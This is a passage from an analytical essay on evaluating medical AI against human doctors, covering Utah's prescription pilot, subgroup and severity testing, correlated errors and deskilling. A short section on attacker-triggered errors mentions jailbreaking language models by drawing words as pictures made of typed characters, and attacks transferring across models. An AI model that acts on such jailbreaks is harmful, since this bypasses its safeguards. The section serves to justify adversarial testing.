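Some of the most useful safety findings came from people who examined the drugs instead of the agreement rate. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several medicines on the list. The May memorandum then proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and asking patients on certain blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice. Such a clause matters more as fewer physicians review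 the AI's decisions before they reach patients.

In a better test before phase three, independent physicians would decide each request without seeing the AI's answer, and they would be able to read the full record and question the patient. The state could then randomly assign suitable patients to AI renewal or their usual renewal process and track hospital visits, abnormal laboratory results and lapses in treatment in both groups. Preventing lapses is the main argument for the pilot. The policy office acknowledged in its three-month update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

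### The pilot's status and its successors

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, the policy office had formed a working group with the licensing board and begun an independent review. The review partly answers a criticism from March, when Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that nobody planned to evaluate the system independently after launch. In early November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from its list. The contract's first 12 months ended in late October 2026, and the contract can be extended once, by up to a year.

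Utah has approved similar arrangements elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced in October, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic-floor exercises. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators.

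Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI writes new prescriptions, though only for eight creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Even if none of those 500 patients had a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which may be tolerable for an acne cream but would not be for a blood thinner.

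Two features of the new pilots come closer to the rule of retesting when the human's role shrinks. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews, so the company does not evaluate its own work. The companies running the refill and exercise pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, which lets the state demand new evidence. But the approval will be worth little if regulators base it only on how often physicians agreed with the AI.

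## Checking subgroups, rare cases and the severity of errors

An AI can match doctors on average and still do much worse than them for some patients. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, 900 of them in one group and 100 in another. Doctors find 90% of the cases in both groups. The AI finds 93% in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one.

| Group | People with the disease | Cases doctors miss | Cases the AI misses |
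|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 900 | 90 | 63 |
| Smaller | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 93 |

The AI finds 90.7% of all cases and passes a test of parity, but it misses three times as many cases in the smaller group as doctors do. Its detection rate is three percentage points higher than doctors' in the larger group and 20 points lower in the smaller one, so it does worse than doctors overall wherever the smaller group makes up more than about 13% of patients. In a hospital where that share is a quarter, it would find about 87% of cases and fail the same test.

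Subgroup results matter even to someone who cares only about the total. A clinic that knew these figures could use the AI for the larger group and doctors for the smaller one, and would miss 73 cases instead of 93 or 100. But this works only if staff can tell which group a patient belongs to before the AI reads the image.

### Gaps between demographic groups

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared CheXzero with radiologists in this way. CheXzero was trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, without labelled diagnoses. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, it detected three conditions about as well as three radiologists, or better. Its area under the curve was between 0.92 and 0.94. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random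 image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then calculated how much more often each reader missed a condition in one group than in another. For all three conditions, the gaps were larger for the model than for the radiologists, especially between white men and Black women.

The model's gaps also appeared in data from Boston, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam, and a second model gave similar results. In the Spanish data, the gap between men and women exceeded five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between adults under 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of them. The largest gap was 100 points, for breathing tubes in the neck, but only 163 images showed one, and probably few of those patients were young.

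The comparison with radiologists is less certain than the gaps. Yang and colleagues report P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which probably come from comparing 1,000 resampled versions of the same few hundred images and greatly overstate the evidence. They also averaged the three radiologists' results. If one radiologist missed more disease in women and another missed more in men, the average would look fairer than either of them.

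An AI can widen the performance gap between two groups while doing better than people in both. If radiologists find 80% of cases in each group and an AI finds 95% in one and 85% in the other, the AI introduces a ten-point gap but finds more cases in both groups. A human-parity criterion should therefore compare the AI with people within each group. Whether the gap is fair when every group gains is a separate question, and evaluators should report the gap so that others can judge it.

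Withholding patients' race from a model may not remove the gaps. Yang and colleagues could identify Black patients from CheXzero's internal representation of their X-rays with an area under the curve of 0.78, while radiologists guessing race from the same images did little better than chance. The researchers suspect that this encoding of race contributes to the gaps, but the result does not prove that the model uses race when it detects disease.

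Newer general-purpose models can also have performance gaps between groups, and the prompt can affect those gaps. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten statistically significant differences between groups, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none. Evaluators should therefore repeat the subgroup tests when a developer changes the prompt, although finding no significant differences does not prove equal performance. Comparisons by race also require data on race, which the MASAI trial did not collect.

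### Hidden stratification

Patient records do not identify some of the groups on which an AI fails. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a label such as "fracture" covers subtypes that look different and carry different risks. A model can fail on one subtype and still score well overall because it does well on the common ones.

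A hip-fracture detector from Adelaide found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but more than half of the dozen or so that were missed. The detector found every moderately displaced fracture but missed about one of the 228 severely displaced ones, which are usually the easiest for a person to see.

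The paper's example of a collapsed lung is more worrying. A widely copied model had an area under the curve of 0.87 for this condition, but 80% of the affected patients in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it. The area under the curve was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model was therefore much worse at finding patients who were still in danger than those doctors had already treated.

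In 2022 Luke Oakden-Rayner and other colleagues published a fuller audit of a hip-fracture detector in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The detector outperformed radiologists on average, with an area under the curve of 0.994 compared with 0.969. But it failed on some cases that people find easy, and made more errors in patients whose bones were already abnormal, for example because of Paget's disease. The researchers' preset cut-off score also gave very different results at another hospital.

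Another early detector, described in *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopedic Radiography Analysis*, had a sensitivity of 97.1% for hip fractures overall. When it also had to locate the fracture, its sensitivity fell to 20% for one type. These results are old and do not indicate how well current products perform, but the weakness in the testing method remains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures often don't match the patient details available to developers.

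Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups:

- A specialist lists the subtypes in advance and labels them in the test set. This finds only failures that somebody thought to look for.
- A specialist looks through the model's errors for patterns. This is how the researchers discovered the problem with chest drains, but a person can easily overlook a pattern in a rare subtype.
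- An algorithm sorts the images into clusters and compares their error rates. For collapsed lungs, this worked well: 17% of patients in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, it did not separate the subtypes usefully.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. The algorithm usually groups images by the model's internal representations of them, and training leads the model to discard variation that seems irrelevant, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If one of those differences causes errors, the clusters may not reflect it. It makes sense to label the known subtypes, search the errors for others, and test any suspected weakness on new cases.

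### The severity of missed findings

Two readers can miss the same number of abnormal images but cause different amounts of harm. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, with a commercial AI and chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. They wanted to see whether the AI could clear normal X-rays without a radiologist.

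Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of the X-rays to be abnormal. The original hospital reports had missed 158 of these, so their sensitivity was 87.2%. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it also missed 158. A radiologist then graded the severity of each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the hospital reports. A critical miss was one for which he would, for example, phone the referring doctor immediately. A significant miss called for some clinical action, and an insignificant one called for none.

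| Severity of the miss | Hospital reports | AI at the same sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 14 | 27 |
| Significant | 44 | 51 |
| Insignificant | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The AI and the reports had exactly the same sensitivity, but the AI made almost twice as many critical misses. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's condition, which the AI does not do. He concluded that an AI must be more sensitive than radiologists if it is to clear images alone.

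In the study by Plesner and colleagues, the AI had to reach a sensitivity of 95.4% before it made no more critical misses than the reports. At that sensitivity, it missed about 57 abnormal X-rays instead of 158. At 98%, it could still clear 52.7% of the normal X-rays. But the researchers found the 95.4% threshold using the same images on which they measured the AI's performance, and the threshold depends on a few dozen critical misses that one person graded. They rightly ask for a prospective study before anyone relies on it.

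A later study of outpatients, reported in Radiology Business' *AI shows potential to reduce radiologists’ chest X-ray workload*, had more reassuring results. The AI set aside about a fifth of X-rays as having nothing to act on. It missed significant findings in 0.06% of cases and missed no critical ones. But outpatients are generally less ill than hospital patients, so the AI missed no critical findings partly because there were few to miss.

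AI systems that write whole radiology reports can also make more serious errors than their overall ratings suggest. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems published up to 2024. In one evaluation, radiologists counted 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI report and 0.10 per original report. In another, radiologists preferred the AI's report to the original in 40.5% of cases, even though the AI made at least one clinical error for every four reports. Readers may prefer a report because it is clear and complete, so preference is a poor substitute for counting serious errors.

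### Severe harm in advice from language models

Bad advice on treatment can be harmful even when the diagnosis is right. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for written advice. For each case, physicians rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

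Across 20 recent language models and four AI tools designed for clinicians, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. A reviewer who checks only whether each recommendation is sound will therefore miss most of the severe errors. All the models also did worse when the researchers changed case details that were irrelevant to the right advice.

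The 24.6% figure is easy to misuse because there is no human figure to compare it with. Wu and colleagues compared the AI systems with 101 generalist physicians on a combined score, not on the rate of severe harm. The score, a severity-weighted F1, combines the share of recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the answer included. It weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Many AI systems scored higher than the physicians, including physicians who had AI assistance.

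That is evidence that the models gave better advice overall, but it does not establish parity on severe harm. Under these weights, one omission that could cause severe harm counts as much as three that could cause moderate harm. Two advisers with the same score could therefore put very different numbers of patients at risk of severe harm. For severe harm, the study compares the models only with doing nothing, which carried that risk in 37% of cases. Every model did better, but doing nothing is a weak comparison for a patient who could see a doctor.

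The scoring may also favour AI. Language models generated the original list of possible actions, so a good idea that only a physician would have is less likely to earn credit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy physician might do without writing down. The researchers told both physicians and models to be complete, which reduces this problem but probably does not remove it.

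Automated grading is much more reliable when a model has a specific list to check. The grader in this study agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different language models gave answers an absolute score and barely agreed. Their agreement coefficient was about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An evaluator should not treat a single model's score for how harmful an answer is as a measurement.

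### Setting the tests in advance

An evaluator who chooses subgroups after seeing the results can hide a failure by leaving out the group in which it occurred. The evaluator should name the subgroups and severe outcomes beforehand, and set a non-inferiority margin for each. Good candidates are groups underrepresented in the training data, subtypes that are dangerous to miss, and types of case on which earlier systems failed.

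The table shows a hypothetical plan for a hip-fracture detector. It assumes that the AI and radiologists each find 90% of fractures in every group, and uses the earlier formula with a 90% chance of passing each test.

| Group | Margin, in points | Fractures needed | Fractures in the test set | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5 | 756 | 1,500 | Enough to judge |
| Men | 10 | 189 | 400 | Enough to judge |
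| Subtle fractures | 5 | 756 | 90 | Add cases from other archives |
| Patients with Paget's disease | 10 | 189 | 6 | Too few to judge |

The margin is narrower for subtle fractures because an untreated small crack can become a displaced fracture. The evaluator may add cases from other archives here, since sensitivity within a group does not depend on how common the group is. But the evaluator must then calculate the overall result with the groups in their normal proportions.

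For Paget's disease, the evaluator should publish the result as "not known". A test with few patients can miss even a very large gap. In the example that opened this section, the AI did 20 points worse than doctors in the smaller group. If a test included only 20 people with the disease from that group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44 points worse than doctors to four points better. Until there is more evidence, a hospital can have a radiologist read the images of patients known to have Paget's disease.

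The choice of weights for harm is contentious, but sometimes it doesn't change which side did more harm. In the Danish study, the AI had 13 more misses than the reports in the critical category, 7 more in the significant category and 20 fewer in the insignificant category, so it did more harm under any weights that increase with severity. With weights of 1 for insignificant misses, 8 for significant and 24 for critical, the totals are 1,136 for the AI and 788 for the reports.

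If one reader makes more critical errors and the other makes more moderate ones, the result depends on how each type of error is weighted. The evaluator should report the result under several sets of weights. Wu and colleagues chose their weights largely because those weights produced a stable ranking of models. That is useful for a leaderboard, but it doesn't establish that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A weighted total can also let many small improvements compensate for a death. A separate limit on critical errors, set relative to the human rate, prevents this.

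### Whether any system could pass

One objection is that every system will fail if the evaluator tests enough subgroups. Suppose an AI is exactly as good as doctors in 20 patient groups and has a 90% chance of passing the test in each. If the results are independent, it has only a 12% chance of passing all 20. Rejecting it would deprive patients of a system as good as their doctors.

This is a good reason to keep the list of decisive groups short. Even with five groups, the chance of passing all of them is only 59%, and raising it to 90% takes about 50% more cases in each group. The evaluator can still examine other groups. If the system does poorly in one of them, the evaluator should collect new cases and test again before rejecting it, unless the failure is so large and dangerous that waiting would be reckless.

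The other objection is that people rarely face such tests. A hospital does not usually check whether a new radiologist reads X-rays of men and women equally well, or how she performs on patients with Paget's disease. Testing an AI more closely is partly justified because its flaws, unlike hers, reach every site that uses it. But an AI should not have to be equally good for everyone when people are not. If radiologists find 70% of cases of a difficult subtype and 90% of the rest, an AI that finds 72% and 91% meets a human-parity criterion for both groups.

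That comparison requires human results for each subgroup, and hospitals can collect more of them than they usually do. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and flagged 5,289 disagreements. An outside radiologist reviewed them in less than five hours and found 47 X-rays with clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* used a similar method at a British hospital trust and found rates of missed findings from 0.02% for rib fractures to 0.92% for emphysema.

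Such audits underestimate human error because they can't detect a finding that both the software and the radiologist missed. An evaluator who used them as the baseline could therefore reject an AI that performs as well as the radiologists. To avoid this, other radiologists should also read a random sample of the X-rays on which the software and the report agreed.

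## Comparing the kinds of error AI and people make

An AI and a doctor can make the same number of equally severe errors and still expose patients to different risks. They may fail on different cases. An AI's failures may affect many hospitals at once, colleagues may be less likely to notice them, and an attacker may be able to cause them. A human-parity criterion that compares only error rates does not account for these differences.

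### Error consistency

If a doctor and an AI are each right in 90 of 100 cases, they could be wrong about the same ten patients or each wrong about a different ten. Error consistency measures how often two readers are both right or both wrong on the same cases, beyond what chance would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced it to compare people with image-recognition software.

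Let p₁ and p₂ be the two readers' accuracies. If their errors are independent, the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong should be about:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 1 means both readers fail on the same cases, and 0 means their failures overlap only as much as chance predicts. The correction for chance matters because accurate readers agree on most cases even when their errors are unrelated. Two independent readers who are each 95% accurate agree 90.5% of the time (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026).

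For a doctor and an AI who are each 90% accurate, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

| Cases both get wrong, of 100 | Agreement | Error consistency | Cases at least one gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 100 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 | 99 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 95 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 90 |

Suppose a doctor and an AI each misdiagnose ten patients in the same set of cases. If they fail on the same ten, the AI is useless as a second reader, but replacing the doctor with it would not change which patients are misdiagnosed. If they fail on different patients, the AI could in principle help correct all of the doctor's errors, but replacing her with it would mean misdiagnosing ten patients she would have diagnosed correctly. The hospital may not catch those errors, because it designed its safeguards around the mistakes doctors make. The hip-fracture detector that failed on some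 cases people find easy illustrates this risk.

Error consistency records only whether each reader was right, so two different wrong diagnoses count as a shared failure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds that the measure's possible range depends on the gap between the two readers' accuracies, and that it is undefined if neither reader makes any errors. Evaluators should therefore report the underlying counts with it.

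*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares radiologists with an AI on 454 cancers. Both found 205 and both missed 145, while the AI alone found 66 and the radiologists alone found 38. Error consistency is about 0.54. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 85. Some of the 145 that both missed may not have been visible on a mammogram.

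Other studies differ on how much the errors overlap. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot with only 30 cases, the AI and the radiologists had just one badly read case in common. But *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* examined 13 malignant lesions that an AI had failed to locate and found that people were usually wrong about them too, with a median error rate of 62.6%. A hospital therefore needs to measure the overlap on its own cases.

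### Disagreements in the Singapore mammography study

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) had 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Each read all the mammograms without AI, then again with AI after a month's break. The researchers counted the readings in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

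| Readers | Readings | AI right, reader wrong | Reader right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 2,000 | 174 | 145 |
| Senior residents | 2,000 | 238 | 142 |
| Junior residents | 4,500 | 560 | 278 |

Replacing the consultants with the AI would correct 174 readings and introduce errors in 145 others. The error rate would fall only slightly, from 16.3% to 14.8%, but different women would get the wrong results. The types of error would also change, since 157 of the 174 corrected readings were missed cancers, while 79 of the 145 new errors would be false alarms. These figures count individual readings, so one difficult mammogram can appear up to four times among the consultants' results.

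As a second reader, the AI could help correct up to 174 of the consultants' errors, but only if somebody can tell whether the AI or the consultant is right. Goh and colleagues do not state whether the counts come from the session with AI or the one without. The counts fit the session with AI, because only the sensitivities from that session imply the same AI miss rate (20.4%) for all three groups. If so, the consultants had already seen the AI's correct result in those 174 readings and still answered wrongly. A third reader might settle such disagreements better.

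A second reader is also less useful if it copies the first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When a language model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The clinician and the model should therefore each commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

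### A hundred hospitals with the same flaw

Suppose 100 hospitals use separate systems, each of which fails independently on one day in a hundred. On average, one hospital fails each day. Six or more fail on the same day about once in five years, and the chance that all of them fail on a given day is one in 10²⁰⁰. If the hospitals instead share a model with a flaw that appears on one day in a hundred, the average is still one failure a day, but every hospital fails on the day the flaw appears and none fails on the other 99.

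If each failure harms only that hospital's own patients, the total harm is the same too. But hospitals often depend on one another. If a region can redirect patients from up to five hospitals at a time, independent failures almost never exceed its capacity, while the shared flaw exceeds it three or four times a year. Second opinions also lose their value. If two hospitals each miss 10% of cases independently, the chance that both miss a patient's disease is 1%. If both rely on the same model and it makes the same error each time, the chance is 10%.

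Correlation also makes a trial less informative. If the 100 hospitals run for 60 days without a failure, that is 6,000 hospital-days, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.05% for the daily failure rate. That calculation assumes independent failures. If a flaw would affect every hospital on the same day, there have been only 60 independent trials and the limit is about 5%. A flaw that appears on one day in a hundred has a 55% chance of not appearing during the 60 days.

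### How far language models share errors

Models from different suppliers may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set and 42% on the other. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

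Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which inflates these figures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this across 38 models and ten groups of tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared wrong answers averaged 0.09 for the models whose writing differed most and 0.17 for those whose writing was most alike.

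Agreement between models is less reassuring when they share even a moderate proportion of their errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and grouped some of them in threes. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

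Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially and sometimes reversed. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question could appear hard only because all the models share the same weakness. They acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is correct.

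Human results can help to distinguish a blind spot shared by AI systems from a case that is hard for everyone. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that five AI systems all failed on the same eight of 150 primary care cases, and that on seven of the eight, every physician who attempted the case also failed. Those seven were probably just hard. A patient is harmed either way, but a different supplier or a human reader could help with a blind spot and not with a case that everyone gets wrong.

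### Whether people can anticipate and catch the errors

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI errors are harder to anticipate than human ones. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, make related mistakes together, do worse when tired, and often admit when they don't know something. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns, such as counting surgical instruments so that none is left inside a patient. Schneier and Sanders think language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, on easy topics as well as hard ones, and with no loss of confidence.

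Wind and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how consistently it chose the same option when asked the same question repeatedly. Average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could cause serious harm, a gap too small for a doctor to rely on as a warning. Many models made dangerous errors on the same questions, with more than half choosing a dangerous answer on 15 of the 200. Careful testing could therefore reveal some of an AI's weak points in advance, even if a doctor using it could not guess them.

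One reply to Schneier and Sanders is that human errors also cluster across people. Doctors who trained from the same textbook share its mistakes, a whole night shift may be tired at once, and doctors at many hospitals can follow the same faulty guideline. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found signs of shared errors among people who judged cancer cases without AI. Their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if individual errors had been independent. An evaluator should compare an AI's simultaneous failures with those of people, not with complete independence.

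Another reply is that a developer can correct an AI's error everywhere at once, while changing the habits of thousands of doctors may take years. Suppose a bad habit harms one patient a day in each of ten hospitals for 200 days, or 2,000 people in total. An AI flaw that harms one patient a day in each of 100 hospitals harms fewer people only if the developer fixes it in under 20 days. This is possible, but somebody must notice the flaw first, and an update can spread a new flaw just as quickly.

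The share of errors that colleagues catch can matter as much as the error rate. Suppose people and an AI each make errors in 5% of cases, and colleagues catch 80% of the human errors but only 40% of the AI's. Human errors then reach 1% of patients and AI errors reach 3%. To do no more harm than people, the AI would need an error rate of about 1.7%.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* measured how often a second reader corrected an AI's false alarms. The reader corrected 63% of false alarms caused by large benign calcium deposits, 46% caused by small ones, and 21% caused by benign masses. Missed cancers are probably harder to catch, because the AI leaves no mark for the reader to question.

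*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports a result that looks more encouraging. When most of the study's radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right 76 out of 86 times. But this isn't the share of the AI's errors that radiologists caught, because it leaves out the errors that most of them accepted.

### Errors that an attacker can trigger

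An ordinary test measures how often an AI fails on cases that arise naturally. An attacker looks for a case on which the AI fails and then uses that case repeatedly. Schneier and Sanders note that some tricks that work on language models, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people, but others would fool nobody. For example, one group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing words as pictures made of typed characters. An attacker may not need access to the model in use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which attacks developed against one model also defeated others with a similar structure.

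Suppose a service receives 10,000 prescription requests, 100 of them fraudulent. Its staff mishandle 1% of the honest requests and approve 10% of the fraudulent ones, for a total of 109 errors. An AI mishandles only 0.1% of the honest requests, but fraudsters have found a wording that it always approves, so it makes about 110 errors. In a test using only honest requests, the AI would have made a tenth as many errors as the staff. If word of the trick spreads and 200 of the 10,000 requests are fraudulent, the AI makes about 210 errors and the staff make 118.

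### What to add to a human-parity criterion

A criterion should limit how often the AI and the person checking it are both wrong on the same case. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital run the AI on cases its clinicians have already judged without help, then count the errors each made. In their example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 80, the AI alone in 60 and both in 15, which is more than twice the number expected if their errors were independent. They suggest, for example, rejecting an AI if joint errors exceed 1.2 times that expected number.

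That threshold has two drawbacks. By their own calculation, a pair whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The ratio also penalises accuracy. An AI that was wrong in only ten cases, all of which the clinician also got wrong, would have about ten times the expected number of joint errors, but fewer joint errors than the AI in the example. It seems better to limit the joint error rate itself, with a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm, which Amoei and colleagues also recommend.

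A single hospital can't control how many others use the same model, so a regulator or a joint purchaser has to limit failures across hospitals. It could cap the number of hospitals that may lose the service at once, require each hospital to have a fallback that doesn't depend on the model, and release updates to a few hospitals first. Allowing at most 20 hospitals per model would reduce the worst day from 100 failures to 20, but only if the models don't fail together. The regulator should check this by testing them on the same cases.

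The criterion should also require independent testers to spend a fixed amount of time trying to make the AI commit dangerous errors, including with methods that have worked on other models. Similar attempts to deceive human staff would provide the baseline. Even if the testers find nothing, a more skilled or patient attacker might succeed, so the hospital also needs a way to report attacks and block them quickly.

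Finally, the criterion should require evaluators to measure how often the usual staff catch the AI's errors. They can do this by planting wrong recommendations among stored cases, as in the trial in Pakistan. They should also plant known human errors, then compare the shares of cases in which an AI error and a human error would reach a patient. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 28% to 54%, while catching 80 of 200 narrows it to between 33% and 47%.

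## Keeping the human baseline valid once people rely on the AI

Once a hospital adopts an AI, its doctors begin to work differently, so a baseline measured beforehand may no longer describe them. Their unaided skill may decline, an effect researchers call deskilling. Better tools may also improve their results. The doctors who still work without AI may no longer be typical of the profession.

Better tools raise the baseline. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a trial of 795 patients at four Danish centres, doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. A rival product that let them find adenomas in 52% of patients would beat doctors working alone, but a hospital that already had the first product would make its care worse by switching.

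The baseline can also move even when nobody's skill changes. Suppose half of a country's 100 radiologists find 85% of cancers and the other half find 75%, for an average of 80%. If 40 of the weaker radiologists and ten of the stronger ones start using AI, the 50 who still work unaided average 83%. An evaluator who measures only those 50 will hold the next AI to a higher standard. A change in the mix of cases can also move the baseline. If an AI clears the easy images, doctors will make more errors per image on the rest, even if they are just as skilled as before.

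### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine. Four Polish centres introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021, then used it on some days and not on others, following a randomised schedule. The paper compares colonoscopies from about three months before the introduction with those done on days without AI in the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

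Before the four centres introduced the AI, their doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Detection fell at all four centres, by 6.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

One objection is that the later patients differed from the earlier ones. More of them were men, which should have raised detection, but their median age was 59 rather than 62, which should have lowered it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of patients had come.

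Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might explain the result, including the rise in colonoscopies from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel faster, and the researchers had no data on inspection time.

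The results from days with AI also suggest that something besides deskilling lowered detection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, still below the original 28.4%. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points. A heavier workload would lower detection with or without AI. Deskilling could too, if doctors also moved the camera less carefully when the AI was on, because the software can only mark what the camera captures.

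The missing adenomas were probably not the most dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

### Studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

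| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

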